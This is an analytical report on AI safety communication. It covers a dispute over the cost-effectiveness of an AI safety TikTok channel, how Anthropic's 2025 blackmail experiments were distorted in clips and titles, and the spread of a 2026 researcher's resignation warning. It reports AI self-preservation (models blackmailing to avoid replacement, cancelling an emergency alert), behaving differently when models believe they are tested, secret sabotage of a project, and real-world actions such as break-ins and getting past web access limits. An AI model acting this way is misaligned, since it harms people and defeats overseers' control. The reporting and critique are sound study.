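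- **Alignment of message** runs from −1 to 1, and depends on how far the evaluator wants viewers to hear that message. (It has nothing to do with aligning AI systems.)

Both evaluators already had views on Trazzi's channel. Abramovitch had argued against funding it a few weeks earlier, although he said he had planned the valuation before he saw the proposal. Chen had donated to it. They encouraged readers to enter their own scores and did not think the results should cause large shifts in funding.

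For Trazzi's TikTok channel, they assumed a cost of $24,000 and calculated 18 minutes per dollar. Trazzi first called this figure quality-adjusted, but in a later comment compared it with plain viewer-minutes. The arithmetic shows that it was plain. At $24,000, 18 minutes per dollar comes to 432,000 minutes, about a tenth of Trazzi's own total of 4.15 million, which matches his complaint that their total was wrong by a factor of ten. If the 18 had included their overall quality score of 0.1 for his TikToks, they would have credited him with 4.3 million plain minutes, more than he claimed. Their quality-adjusted result was therefore about 1.8 minutes per dollar.

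The main error was probably the assumed length of the clips. Abramovitch had view counts but no watch time for TikTok, so he multiplied the views by an average TikTok length and an assumed share watched. The published figures imply about 5.2 million views at five seconds each, which is consistent with a 15-second video watched a third of the way through. Fifteen seconds is about right for TikTok as a whole, but most of Trazzi's successful clips ran for over a minute. Trazzi's own total works out at about 48 seconds a view.

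Each man blamed the other for the missing data. Abramovitch said he had asked for viewer-minutes but received view counts. Trazzi said the request came on the day of publication, that TikTok offers no easy way to add up watch time, and that the evaluators had turned down his suggestion to delay.

### From 18 to 389, and a score cut in half

Trazzi recalculated the result as 389 quality-adjusted minutes per dollar. He used his own watch-time figure of 4.15 million minutes and a cost of $8,000, because he had worked only four weeks under the grant. Those figures give 519 minutes per dollar before adjusting for quality. Reaching 389 requires an overall quality score of 0.75, while the evaluators' score of 0.1 would give 52. Trazzi presented 389 as a correction of watch time and cost, but it seems to depend just as much on a higher quality score.

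The figure of 389 also predates the best-known concession in the dispute. Trazzi posted it early on 13 September 2025. Later that day he scored his ten most popular clips and gave the channel 3 for audience, 0.9 for fidelity and 0.75 for alignment of message, or about 2.0 overall. On 14 September Neel Nanda, a researcher at Google DeepMind who had helped to fund the channel, objected that 0.9 was hard to imagine for anything on TikTok. Trazzi agreed and cut fidelity to 0.45, lowering the overall score to about 1.0. The copy of his original comment under the newsletter edition of *How cost-effective are AI safety YouTubers?* includes the 389 but none of these scores. Correcting the figure therefore means recalculating it from the start, not halving it because he later halved his fidelity score.

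| Cost used | With Abramovitch's quality score (0.1) | With Trazzi's final quality score (1.0) |
|---|---|---|
| $26,000, for 13 weeks | 16 | 162 |
| $8,000, for 4 weeks | 52 | 525 |

All four results use Trazzi's total of 4.15 million minutes. During the argument, Abramovitch raised his cost estimate to $26,000, counting $2,000 for each of the 13 weeks since Trazzi's first TikTok in June. That estimate is the right one for this total, because both cover June to September. Trazzi's $8,000 estimate omits the cost of nine weeks of work, although the total includes the views that work produced.

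His point about the future was reasonable, though. About four fifths of the views he reported from mid-July came in the four weeks of the grant. If the minutes followed the views, those weeks produced about 3.3 million minutes for $8,000, or roughly 410 plain minutes per dollar, compared with 160 for the whole period. For a donor deciding whether to pay for another month, the 410 is the more relevant figure, with some allowance for the luck of the Schmidt clip.

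The remaining disagreement is about quality, which Trazzi scores ten times as high as Abramovitch does. Abramovitch and Chen estimate that good AI safety channels on YouTube produce 150 to 300 quality-adjusted minutes per dollar, and a Super Bowl advertisement 24. At full cost, Trazzi's TikToks fall just inside the range for good channels if his scores are used, but below the Super Bowl advertisement if Abramovitch's are.

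### Fidelity to the interview or to the viewer

The largest part of the gap comes from the fidelity scores, 0.1 against 0.45. Abramovitch thought that clips of other people's podcasts don't do a great job of getting a message across. Trazzi replied that the clips with the most watch time last two to four minutes and make their point more crisply than an average minute of podcast. Both could be right, because Trazzi was judging how much of the speaker's message survives in the clip, while Abramovitch's definition of fidelity is about how well the audience receives it.

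In his objection, Nanda pictured viewers who scroll idly, see a bit of the clip as part of an endless stream, and don't properly engage even when something catches their interest. Trazzi answered with figures on how many people finished the Schmidt clip and then followed the channel. But he said he halved the score because Abramovitch had given 0.5 to The Cognitive Revolution, a long AI podcast, and he didn't want to rate his best clips above it. This made his scores consistent with the others but didn't settle how much a scrolling viewer takes in. Someone would have to ask viewers to find that out, because neither watch time nor a close reading of the clip can show it.

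A score of 0.1 still looks too low for the longer clips, since it makes ten minutes of Hinton or Harris explaining a danger worth one minute of Miles. But 0.45 looks high for a channel whose second-biggest listed clip is about the privacy of chat logs.

The audience scores, 2 and 3, are closer together. Abramovitch assumed a lower-quality audience for short videos, and Trazzi pointed to the age and income of his viewers. Miles got 12, partly because of an informal poll. Abramovitch asked about 50 people which AI safety YouTubers they watched, and all of them named Miles first. Three said they worked in the field because of his videos. Only about four of the 50 worked in AI safety; Abramovitch met most of the others at Mox, a San Francisco workspace, or at a local social event. Trazzi objected that Miles had for years been practically the only AI safety YouTuber, so people were almost bound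 to name him. That weakens the poll, but the three careers still count in Miles's favor, and Trazzi could cite only people who had found the field through his long podcast, not through his clips.

Trazzi also questioned the assumption that people watch 33% of a video, which the evaluators used where creators had sent no data. *Retrospective and Learnings from AI in Context's First Two Videos* reports averages of 29% and 35% for two long, expensively produced videos about AI, so the assumption works well for those. Trazzi's most popular podcasts averaged 12%. If other podcasts are similar, the formula credited some of them with nearly three times their actual watch time, which would make short clips look worse by comparison.

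### Whether a minute is the right unit

Michael Dickens, a commenter on the valuation, objected to counting all minutes equally. He argued that the hundredth minute someone watches probably matters far less than the first. A two-minute clip may introduce an idea to someone new to it, while the last half hour of a long podcast often goes to someone who is already convinced. When he ranked the channels by views per dollar, Trazzi's TikToks came first with 217, and the next channel had 36. When he combined views and minutes in a geometric mean, they came fifth out of ten. But he was still using the mistaken watch time. Raising the minutes ninefold would triple that score and put Trazzi first again.

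Abramovitch answered by asking when anyone had last taken action because of a video less than a minute long. He also said he would rather have five or six million people watch an hour-long video than 100 million watch a two-minute one. His example partly supports Dickens, because the long video he preferred would also produce at least one and a half times as much viewing time, at 300 to 360 million viewer-minutes compared with 200 million for the short one.

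Advertising rates are better evidence for Abramovitch. Spartz reported that a view of a short video earns 10 to 100 times less than a view of a long one. Part of the gap comes from watch time, since a viewer who watches a third of a ten-minute video stays for about 200 seconds, roughly four times as long as Trazzi's average. Even per minute watched, short video is worth between 2.5 and 25 times less to an advertiser. Spartz concluded that short-form creators have very little influence over their audiences, and chose not to make short videos himself. A gap that large is hard to dismiss, although advertisers pay for sales, and buying a product isn't the same as understanding an argument.

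Mox has already used viewer-minutes to advertise a three-month fellowship for 20 video creators, including makers of TikToks and Reels, on the grounds that a dollar buys about 120 viewer-minutes of attention. That figure doesn't include the disputed quality scores, so it doesn't measure what viewers got from the time.

*Stop chasing views*, a piece of advice for AI safety creators, argues that attention is the wrong goal and that a video reduces the risk only if somebody does something useful because of it. Trazzi came to a similar view. A few days after the valuation appeared, he proposed dropping minutes and multiplying views by the share of viewers who act on a call to action, such as a request to email a representative. His own clips had no calls to action, so his whole channel would have scored zero. He had left them out because TikTok viewers who might have watched a clip again swipe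 away when it ends with a request, and the clip then reaches fewer people. He called his proposed measure a bit short-sighted, since some videos may be only the first step in a change that takes years.

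## Anthropic's blackmail experiment, from research report to video

Trazzi's clip of Tristan Harris describing Anthropic's blackmail results drew 176,000 views. In 2025 the company had tested how AI models acting as office assistants behave when they learn that someone plans to replace them. Many of the models threatened to expose that person's affair. The researchers explained plainly how artificial the test was, so anyone can compare their caveats with what viewers later heard.

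### A fictional company and two ways out

Anthropic ran the first test on one model, Claude Opus 4, and published the result in May 2025 in the model's system card, the safety report that accompanies a release. Fortune (2025) reported that the model had access to a fictional company's email, where it learned that another AI system was about to replace it and that the engineer responsible for the replacement was having an affair. Nolan (2025), in *Leading AI models show up to 96% blackmail rate*, adds that the researchers encouraged the model to consider the long-term consequences of its responses. They left it two real options, accepting its replacement or trying blackmail. It tried blackmail in most runs.

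In a larger study in June, the researchers named the behaviour "agentic misalignment", meaning that an AI system able to act on its own chooses to do harm to reach its goals. They tested 16 models from Anthropic, OpenAI, Google, Meta, xAI, DeepSeek and others. According to Lawfare, a publication on law and national security, they told each model that a company had bought it to handle email. They gave it a benign goal, such as promoting American manufacturing, and let it read the company's archive, send messages and run commands. The person with the affair was now an executive called Kyle Johnson, who intended to wipe the model at 5 p.m. that day.

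VentureBeat gives blackmail rates for five of the models: 96% for Claude Opus 4 and Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash, 80% for OpenAI's GPT-4.1 and xAI's Grok 3 Beta, and 79% for DeepSeek-R1. Nolan calls 79% the lowest rate, but a chart caption in the VentureBeat article gives a range of 65% to 96%, so 79% was presumably the lowest of only those five.

In a separate scenario, set at a military contractor, all 16 models leaked confidential documents at least some of the time when the company's direction conflicted with their goals, even though nobody threatened to replace them. The videos mostly describe an AI trying to avoid being shut down. The leaks are arguably closer to Carlsmith's argument, because a conflict over goals was enough to cause them.

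The researchers also tried two changes to the blackmail test. In the first, adding explicit instructions, such as not to use personal affairs as leverage, lowered the blackmail rate from 96% to 37%. In the second, they asked Claude to judge whether the situation was real. It blackmailed in 55.1% of the runs where it concluded the situation was real and in 6.5% of those where it thought it was being tested. Both rates are far below 96%, so asking the question seems to have changed what the model did.

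The team used a separate scenario, in which a person could die, to find out whether there was anything the models would refuse to do. An accident trapped the executive in a server room, and the model could cancel the emergency alert, an ability meant for drills. Most models cancelled it, at rates of up to 94%. Anthropic called this set-up "extremely contrived" and even less probable than the blackmail scenario.

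The researchers' main caveat, which applies to the whole study, was that they had "forced models into binary choices between failure and harm"; they expected real workplaces to offer better alternatives. Newstex's *AI models resort to blackmail when threatened* quotes them on "preventing the model from having an easy way out". SFist (2025) reported that they knew of no case of this kind in real use. Benjamin Wright, one of the authors, told VentureBeat that the tests left out safeguards such as a person or a second AI checking the model's output. His colleague Aengus Lynch said that permission barriers kept most systems at the time from doing such things.

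### Harris, a 33-second clip and a one-word answer

Trazzi praised the Harris clip as a summary that most people could follow, but his one-sentence description doesn't show how many of the caveats Harris mentioned. Harris told the story again, at greater length, on the podcast *Modern Wisdom* in April 2026. Shortform's summary of that episode, *AI Expert Warns*, gives blackmail rates of 79% to 96% across leading models. It also includes the most basic caveat, that the blackmail took place in "an Anthropic simulation", which suggests that Harris mentioned it.

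Tubescript, a transcript site, has all 105 words of another clip, a 33-second YouTube video about the May experiment, but doesn't name the speaker. The speaker says in the first sentence that Anthropic "made a simulated environment", so even people who swipe away early may hear it. Then come the emails, the affair and the threat. At the end, someone asks whether nobody taught the AI to do that, and the answer is "No, it learned to do that on its own."

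Nobody told the model to blackmail anyone, but a viewer who hears "on its own" will probably imagine an assistant that had many options and picked the worst, when the researchers had left it only two. The speaker could have added, "Anthropic had closed off the easier options and knew of no such case outside a test." At the same pace, that would have taken five seconds and made the clip 38 seconds long.

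A clip that spread in February 2026 shows Daisy McGregor, Anthropic's UK policy chief, speaking at a conference the year before. In the exchange, as NDTV (2026) reports it, she says the model reacts in extreme ways when told it will be shut down, and that Anthropic has published research on the blackmail. Someone asks, "It was ready to kill someone, wasn't it?" and she replies, "Yes."

That answer came from Anthropic, which wrote the experiment's conditions, but it includes none of them. One X account kept the words "in testing" in its caption for the clip, but claimed that McGregor had "just revealed" something Anthropic had published in June 2025.

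News sites then changed the story more than the caption had. *Anthropic exec says Claude threatened to kill engineer* (Chaudhary, 2026) turned a willingness to let someone die into a threat. NDTV's own article describes Claude as "planning the murder of an engineer", though further down it mentions the fictional emails and the stress tests. In the scenario, an accident put an executive in danger and the models cancelled the call for help. That is serious, but it isn't a murder plan, and the engineer appears in the other experiment.

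### "Murder" in the title

Drew Spartz's video about the study runs for more than 13 minutes. According to The Philadelphia Inquirer, he told video creators in Berkeley that it flopped at first. He then changed "blackmail" in the title to "murder", based on a detail buried in Anthropic's paper, and the video reached 10 million views.

Spartz's list of sources, *Sources for No, Seriously, an AI Blackmailed a Researcher To Avoid Shutdown*, still has what looks like the old title. The victim in that title is also wrong, since neither test had a researcher in the role. The death scenario wasn't hard to find, as VentureBeat covered it on the day the study came out and Spartz's list cites a Newsweek article about it.

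Spartz's account is the only evidence of the new title's effect. Videos sometimes take off late for other reasons, and one case with no comparison can't separate the title's effect from luck. His explanation is still plausible, because people see a title before they see anything else. If it's right, longer videos also face pressure to use the most alarming word, because Spartz had plenty of time for caveats but still needed people to click first.

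In the first 20 seconds of the video, Spartz says that an AI blackmailed an employee and that another "literally tried to murder a company employee", according to the transcript in Playing in the World Game's blog post *AI’s go rogue in the service of self-preservation* (2025). He gets to the experiment at 39 seconds, so anyone who leaves before then has heard what sounds like a report of two crimes. Asmongold TV's reaction video, *AI just tried to kill someone to avoid shutdown*, replays this opening, and its host introduces it as attempted murder.

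The rest of the video is much more informative than the clips. It covers the 16 models, the blackmail rates, the effect of explicit instructions, and how behavior differed depending on whether a model thought the scenario was a test or real. It also explains why a system with a harmless goal might resist being switched off, which the one-minute version of Carlsmith's argument had to leave out.

Two of Spartz's statements are wrong or unsupported, and both make the study look stronger than it was. He says that the prompts were "totally neutral" and that the researchers "didn't bias the models in any way". The prompts were neutral in that none asked for blackmail, but the researchers say they forced a choice between failure and harm. Spartz also says that "the godfathers of AI" endorsed the results. His list of sources includes none for this claim, and it dates the talks by Geoffrey Hinton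 and Yoshua Bengio to 2024, before the experiment took place.

"Murder" is easier to defend than "literally" or "employee", because there was no employee. A model that cancels a rescue so that a man will die has done something many people would call murder if a human did it. Lawfare used the word, and so did the researchers in a follow-up a year later.

### Claim by claim

The table compares the researchers' findings with three versions whose wording can be checked. For the McGregor clip, it uses the caption on X, which quotes the exchange about killing.

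| What the researchers reported | 33-second clip | Caption on the McGregor clip | Spartz's video |
|---|---|---|---|
| The company and its staff were fictional | Partly kept: "simulated environment" | Partly kept: "in testing" | Partly kept: a "scenario", from 39 seconds in |
| Models from several companies blackmailed | Missing: one AI | Missing: Claude only | Kept |
| Five named models did so in 79% to 96% of runs | Missing | Missing | Kept, in round numbers |
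| The models had to choose between failure and harm | Missing | Missing | Changed: "totally neutral" prompts |
| In another scenario, most models cancelled an emergency alert | Missing | Changed: Claude is willing to "kill" | Kept, as "murder" |
| That scenario was "extremely contrived" | Does not apply | Missing | Weakened: "even more extreme" |
| Explicit instructions cut blackmail from 96% to 37% | Missing | Missing | Kept |
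| Claude blackmailed far less when it thought it was in a test | Missing | Missing | Kept |
| The tests left out monitoring and human review | Missing | Missing | Missing |
| The authors knew of no case in real use | Missing | Missing | Changed at the start, partly restored near the end |

All three versions indicate somewhere that this was a test, which their titles might not lead one to expect. None of them mentions the forced choice. The omission matters most for the percentages, because 96% is the rate in a scenario researchers built to elicit the behaviour. A viewer who hears the number without that condition may take it for the chance that Claude would blackmail an ordinary user. Spartz's fuller account invites this mistake, while the 33-second clip avoids it because it gives no numbers.

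### A staged test or a true finding

Critics complain that a staged test was presented as a real event, and video makers weren't the only ones to blur the difference. OECD's *AI Models Defy Shutdown* (2025) is an entry in a monitor of AI incidents and hazards. Its AI-generated summary mentions research experiments, but it also refers to blackmail threats "against engineers", although no real engineers were threatened.

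Some of the criticism concerns Anthropic's motives. In a later Anthropic scenario, Claude defied a fictional version of the company's chief executive and helped an employee blow the whistle. The Bureau of Investigative Journalism (2026) noted that researchers construct such scenarios deliberately, which raises questions about the company's incentives and about what the findings prove. In a remark reproduced by Willison (2026), an Anthropic researcher told the journalist Gideon Lewis-Kraus that the blackmail test was meant to give the team something to describe to policymakers, "results that are visceral enough to land with people". If so, the videos used the experiment much as the researchers had hoped, but for a larger audience.

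The result is vivid, but defenders can point out that it held across models from competing companies. The models' written reasoning also makes simple confusion an unlikely explanation. Grok's, for example, included the words "risky and unethical" before it went ahead. Four days after its first report, Fortune (2025) ran an article that defended Anthropic's decision to publish and noted that the company had released Claude Opus 4 with stricter safety protocols than any earlier model. The public would know less if alarming headlines led companies to stop publishing such tests.

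The defenders are right about the central finding. A staged test was enough to show that leading models could resort to blackmail, which many people would have doubted in 2025. It is much weaker evidence of whether, or how often, they would do so in a real office. "AI models blackmailed a fictional executive in a test" is therefore a fair summary even for a very short clip, but "An AI tried to murder an employee" is not. The retitled video suggests that claims of the second kind may bring in millions of views.

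### Newer models and real websites

Several of the caveats are now out of date. Anthropic's *Teaching Claude why*, published in May 2026, reports that every Claude model since Claude Haiku 4.5 has had a perfect score on the test, meaning it never blackmails. The company now thinks the behaviour came mainly from the model's initial training on large amounts of text, and that later safety training did too little to discourage it. That safety training consisted mostly of conversations, with no practice at using tools such as email. The Next Web's *Anthropic says Claude learned to blackmail by reading stories about evil AI* (2026) attributes the behaviour to science fiction in the training text. Either way, "it learned to do that on its own" now looks misleading, since the model probably picked up the idea from text written by people.

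The perfect scores may not show how Claude would behave in real situations. Anthropic withheld the full results of a similar set of tests from the Haiku 4.5 system card, which Willison quotes. The model had remarked so often that it was being tested that the company didn't trust the results to represent real situations. Training on scenarios similar to the test can also teach a model to pass without improving its behavior much elsewhere. Claude Sonnet 4.5 reached a blackmail rate near zero that way, but it misbehaved in unfamiliar situations much more often than Claude Opus 4.5 did. The perfect scores also cover only Claude, not the other companies' models in the 2025 study.

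*Agentic Misalignment in Summer 2026* (Lynch, Hughes and colleagues, 2026) reports new failures in simulations of newer models from six companies. In one scenario, Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro objected to a research project and secretly tampered with it in 11 of 20 runs. The paper states that these were "not real-world incidents" and that the researchers had gone looking for failures, so the rates shouldn't serve as a ranking.

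They also cite a case from outside the laboratory. *Malicious AI* (Schneier, 2026) quotes a software maintainer who rejected code from an AI agent whose owner was unknown. He wrote that the agent then published a "hit piece" about him to shame him into accepting the code. This is the closest real case to the 2025 experiment, because the agent apparently threatened his reputation to get its way. A commenter on Schneier's post objected that nobody can call the agent autonomous without seeing its instructions.

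Anthropic's own incidents are better documented but resemble blackmail less. *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (Anthropic, 2026) describes four cases in which Claude models broke into real organisations' systems during security tests. The researchers had told the models that they were in a simulation with no internet access, but a configuration mistake had connected them to the open internet. Although the researchers intended only a test, a clip maker who said "it was only a test" would be wrong about the effect, because the models broke into real systems.

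The incidents also complicate the blackmail experiment's finding that Claude behaved better when it thought it was in a test. When Anthropic recreated one of them, newer models took harmful actions only after stating that their surroundings were simulated. The recreation really was a simulation, so Anthropic is cautious about applying the result to real systems. But Spartz's explanation, that models hide their bad behaviour when they think people are watching, doesn't fit both results.

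Anthropic's *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use* (October 2026) reported that Claude had exploited a basic software flaw to run commands on a server, submitted a sensitive form on a real website, worked around restrictions to reach data that required a token or a fee, and used link shorteners to get past limits on its web access. Some of the sites belonged to US government agencies. Anthropic judged the real-world impact minimal and the behaviour much less severe than the break-ins. IANS's *Anthropic says Claude AI took unintended actions on US government websites* (2026) reported that Claude Haiku 4.5, the first model to get a perfect score on the blackmail test, sent a police department a tip about a homicide and claimed to remember seeing someone who matched the description.

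None of the October cases involved blackmail, a threat to a person or an attempt to avoid shutdown, so they don't show that the 2025 scenario has come true. But they change which caveats a clip needs. "This has only ever happened in tests" was accurate in June 2025. It may still be accurate for blackmail by one of Anthropic's models, but it is out of date as a general reassurance about AI agents. Mentioning the forced choice is as important as before, and giving the date of the test is more important, because old clips keep circulating. The McGregor clip spread months after Anthropic had released a model that no longer blackmailed in this test.

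A video script for late 2026 takes about 16 seconds to say: "In 2025, leading AI models blackmailed a fictional executive in a test that left them no harmless way to succeed. Newer Claude models don't blackmail anyone in that test, but some have taken actions on real websites that nobody intended."

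## Jacob Coxon's resignation warning in September 2026, as text, interview and clip

The blackmail videos retold other people's research, but Jacob Coxon issued his own warning when he resigned from Anthropic on 8 September 2026. Coxon, a 27-year-old AI researcher, worked on pretraining, the first stage of building a language model, and had moved from OpenAI earlier that year. He announced his resignation in seven posts on X and explained his warning on television the next day, while other people cut and captioned what he had said. *An ex-Anthropic researcher claims that AI could kill us all* (Forlini, 2026) reports that his post had over 150 million views by 10 September.

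Evan Hubinger, who leads Anthropic's Alignment Science team, backed Coxon the same evening. He wrote that "we really do earnestly believe AI could kill all humans" and put the chance at more than 10% within the next decade. He said Anthropic was trying its best but had no plan yet for aligning superintelligence and wasn't clearly on track to get one. NDTV's *AI could kill us all by decade end* also quotes his caveat that the risk from present models is low. He was worried about recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems help to build more capable successors, which then do the same. On 13 September Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, told CNN that he agreed with Coxon much more than he disagreed.

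### The post with 169 million views

By 13 September the first post had 169 million views, according to *I Agree With Jacob* (paddo, 2026). It is 36 words long and takes about 14 seconds to read aloud. In it Coxon says that OpenAI and Anthropic are "racing straight to self-improving superintelligence and gambling with our lives". The sentence about extinction comes in the third post and the remedy in the sixth. Many people saw those in screenshots and news reports, but the view count doesn't show how many. *Anthropic researcher's resignation sends warning about the dangers of AI development* (Huamani, 2026) says that the posts "reached more than 100 million people overnight", but views can outnumber people because one person can view a post several times.

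Coxon wrote that AI's builders "earnestly believe that it could kill us all" before the decade is out. He was reporting their belief and gave no probability, so the sentence is more careful than it sounds. Nolan (2026), in *Anthropic researcher resigns, warning that AI companies are “gambling with our lives”*, cites a 2022 survey in which the typical machine-learning researcher put the chance of extinction or something similarly severe at 5%. Someone who puts the chance of extinction at 5% and someone who puts it at 90% both believe that AI could kill everyone.

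Hubinger put a number on the risk of extinction, but over the next ten years, whereas Coxon's sentence covered about four. The two claims soon merged in paddo's summary, which says Hubinger put the risk at "over 10% this decade". People outside the labs may also understand the number differently. Axios points out that a researcher may say 10% to express enormous uncertainty, while almost nobody would accept that risk when boarding a plane.

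Coxon's credentials changed in the retelling too. He had written that he spent three years doing research "at both OpenAI and Anthropic". The headline on Huamani's *‘Gambling with our lives’* (2026) turned this into three years at Anthropic. Accounts of his time there range from about six weeks to five months.

### "Not yet" and "coming soon"

On 9 September Coxon gave an interview to Anderson Cooper of CNN. *Ex-Anthropic Researcher Jacob Coxon Explains Why He Exposed A.I. Fears* (TMZ, 2026) paraphrases him as saying that present AI doesn't threaten civilisation, but that he is frightened by how fast it is improving itself. This agrees with Hubinger's caveat. Coxon didn't mean that people could relax. *Anthropic Researcher Quits* (Gonzales, 2026) reports that he told WIRED that colleagues call the next year or two "crunch time for humanity".

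TMZ led with the "yet" and told readers that they could "breathe a bit easier". By contrast, the title of Grabien's clip, *Fmr. Anthropic Researcher*, says there is a chance that we could all die from AI "in the immediate future", followed by the line "That is coming soon". The passage Grabien prints is calmer than the title and appears to come from Cooper's interview, though Grabien doesn't name the programme. In it, Coxon insists that AI companies are sincere when they ask for regulation and says they would love an international body to let them proceed at a reasonable pace.

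Both captions can be fair to him, because he claims that today's models are not the danger but that their successors might be within a few years. A viewer who hears only the first part gets reassurance he never offered, while one who hears only the second may think the chatbot on their phone is about to kill them.

Other clips varied as much. The Daily Wire's *Only a few people win from AI hysteria*, a hostile opinion piece, reproduces the captions that Cooper's programme and Fox News put on their clips on X. Good Morning America's *Insiders' new AI warning* (2026) is a 91-second television item. On UpScrolled, a small social app, a user called Citizen Jane (2026) posted a video with a reworded version of the thread. The table compares the wording of the captions and titles, and the clips may contain more.

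| Version | When | Condition | Confidence | Remedy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Coxon's thread | By the end of the decade | The race to self-improving AI goes on | The builders believe it "could" happen | Perhaps a temporary ban on improving models |
| Interview with Cooper | Not with today's AI | AI improves itself | The builders' fear is "completely genuine" | An international body to set the pace |
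| Caption from Cooper's programme | Missing | AI makes itself more intelligent | Companies are "gambling with our lives" | Missing |
| Fox News caption | By the end of the decade | Development doesn't slow down | "Could" | Slowing down, international cooperation |
| TMZ | Not yet, but perhaps this decade | No regulation | "Could" | Regulation |
| Grabien, title | "Immediate future" | Missing | "A chance" | Missing |
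| Good Morning America | By late 2027 | Missing | "Could" | Missing |
| Citizen Jane | By the end of the decade | Missing | The builders "sincerely believe" it "could" happen | Missing |

Only TMZ kept the point that present AI isn't the threat. Of the others, the Fox caption is the most complete, although it opens with "ULTIMATE SUPER WEAPON". According to its last sentence, self-improving AI might be able to take over the world by the end of the decade unless development slows. That sentence is 25 words long, or ten seconds of speech, so the shorter captions could have included a deadline and a condition.

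Alarming images came from Coxon as well as from editors. CBS News' *Ex-Anthropic researcher Jacob Coxon warns AI could grow "smart enough to kill us"* (2026) quotes him as saying that AI development "doesn't look that different" from *Terminator*, which would have given an editor some reason to set his words to footage of film robots.

Pfeiffer and Huo's *Anthropic researcher resigns amid AI safety concerns* (2026), an NPR radio segment of a few minutes, covered much more. The reporter explained recursive self-improvement, said "we're not there yet", described a possible treaty between the United States and China, and explained why no company wants to slow down alone.

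### Few figures from TikTok, Reels and Shorts

Nobody appears to have published a reliable count of how many people saw clips of Coxon on TikTok, Reels or Shorts, and X's figures for a text post don't measure this. The warning did reach Instagram, where Forlini notes that the singer Sheryl Crow urged her followers to take Coxon seriously. *I don’t believe AI will kill us all* (2026), by the journalist Kat Tenbarge, describes "a flood of messages from anxious folks" after she shared a sceptical thread in her Instagram Stories. Her followers are not a representative sample of the public, but the messages show that the fear reached some people who did not follow AI closely.

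Some people who reposted the warning attached it to their own causes. Citizen Jane's post also brings up mass surveillance and automated weapons. Abdul El-Sayed, a Senate candidate in Michigan, posted a video calling for a pause in AI development until it is safe. According to The Daily Wire, he also used it to argue for redistributing the AI companies' profits. Unlike most of the captions, his video kept a remedy, though the remedy was partly his own.

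### Why this warning spread

Insiders had given similar warnings before. *Why did this AI doomer moment break the internet* (Lichtenberg, 2026) compares Coxon's post with two earlier resignations. Jan Leike's resignation from OpenAI in May 2024 drew 6.1 million views, and Mrinank Sharma's from Anthropic in February 2026 drew about 1 million.

paddo credits the replies. Earlier resignations had mostly met with silence from the companies, whereas this time senior people who still worked there said publicly that Coxon was right. Samuel Marks, another Anthropic researcher, added that "the more senior the employee, the more concerned they are". The explanation fits the timing, though it doesn't prove itself. X's post numbers encode when someone posted, and Hubinger's reply came about 83 minutes after Coxon's first post. The number of views the post had by then would show how much it owed to him,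 but that figure doesn't seem to be public.

Coxon gave a different answer in Gizmodo's *AI Doomlord Jacob Coxon's Media Tour Has Begun*, calling it "basically a question of timing" and pointing to AI agents that had recently escaped their test environments. Leike had no such events to point to in 2024, but in the summer of 2026 OpenAI agents hacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, and Anthropic disclosed break-ins by its own models.

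Lichtenberg cites public anger at data centres as another factor. By September, 64% of respondents to a Reuters/Ipsos survey said building them rapidly was not a good thing. People who resent AI companies over electricity bills may well be more willing to believe the worst of them, although resentment isn't a reason to expect extinction. He also describes an availability cascade, in which a claim seems more plausible because people keep hearing it. A cascade can spread a true warning as easily as a false one, so the size of Coxon's audience isn't evidence for or against his claim.

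An exclusive Wall Street Journal interview, published 18 minutes before the thread, also helped the launch, as did people from three AI policy groups who shared it within 15 minutes. The Daily Wire takes this as evidence of an organised campaign, while paddo regards it as an ordinary press embargo. Coxon told Fox that he had not coordinated with any third party. Arranging an exclusive with a newspaper is a kind of coordination, but it is unlikely to explain the 169 million views alone, because thousands of organisations give newspapers exclusives and very few get that many views.

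### No remedy, no proof

Forlini complains that Coxon frightened people without telling them what to do. Coxon named no project to shut down or law to pass, and published no emails or screenshots showing executives ignoring a danger. The technology journalist Taylor Lorenz accused him of "vagueposting and fomenting fear".

He offered a remedy but gave few details. In the thread, he wrote that preventing a global race "may require costly actions such as a temporary ban on improving model capabilities". In his WIRED interview, he suggested that Anthropic and OpenAI could begin by agreeing on limits to recursive self-improvement, with international agreements to follow. He didn't say who would check compliance or where the limits should lie.

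On proof, Coxon's defenders can reply that he wasn't claiming to reveal secrets. He objected to the word "doomer" because the companies' chief executives say much the same in public, and the escapes that Marks cited were already on record. But Forlini has a point about "Neither company is acting responsibly", which is an accusation about conduct. Coxon told WIRED that Anthropic was "far and away the most responsible player" compared with OpenAI and that he didn't think it was cutting corners at the moment. He seems to have meant that joining the race is irresponsible however careful a company is, which a viewer who saw only the first post could not have guessed.

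### Panic that serves the industry

Tenbarge argues that apocalyptic claims help AI companies build market hype and shape regulation, while real people suffer from pollution, sexualised fake images and disinformation. Hamiel (2026) argues in *Human Extinction and the AI Psychosis Factory* that saying AI could wipe out humanity attracts investors because it implies the technology is powerful. Anthropic was preparing to go public at the time.

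In reply, Coxon told Axios' *Scoop* (2026) that he had left two months before his Anthropic shares would have vested, so he had nothing to gain from a higher valuation. This doesn't answer Tenbarge, because the company could profit from his fear even if he didn't. But the critics disagree about who benefits. Merchant (2026), in *The politics and possibilities of 'AI could kill us all'*, also rejects the extinction claim, yet thinks it may help the movement against big technology companies. The first political responses included calls for regulation from 22 governors and members of Congress, by a count The Daily Wire cites. A company might welcome rules that hurt its rivals more, but it would lose a lot of money from a pause on AI development, which makes calling for one a poor way to advertise.

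Whatever the motive, some people were frightened. In *The contagion of fear* (The Observation Deck, 2026), the software engineer Bryan Cantrill recalls falsely telling a crowded computer lab, when he was a student, that a virus was spreading, and then being unable to stop the panic. The comparison is unfair to Coxon in one respect, since Cantrill knew his alarm was false. It fits the captions better, because a correction in a later interview rarely reaches everyone who saw the first clip.

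### Weak grounds

Gary Marcus, a cognitive scientist and longtime critic of claims about AI, published a rebuttal addressed to Cooper. Hamiel recommends it and argues that people who predict extinction never explain how it would happen. He says Coxon's warning depends on superintelligence, which doesn't exist, and on recursive self-improvement, for which he sees no evidence. He also notes that in a report, the research organisation RAND couldn't show that AI would definitely threaten humanity with extinction in any of its scenarios, though it couldn't rule it out.

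The thread covers the power of future systems and the incentives to build them, roughly Carlsmith's first two premises, but includes little about how people would lose control. Others supplied some of the missing steps. Daniel Kokotajlo told NPR that once AI systems control enough data centres, factories and weapons, nobody can recover from losing control of them. Paul Christiano, who joined OpenAI's board that week, wrote that if people build superintelligence without better alignment, "I expect we will permanently lose control of it".

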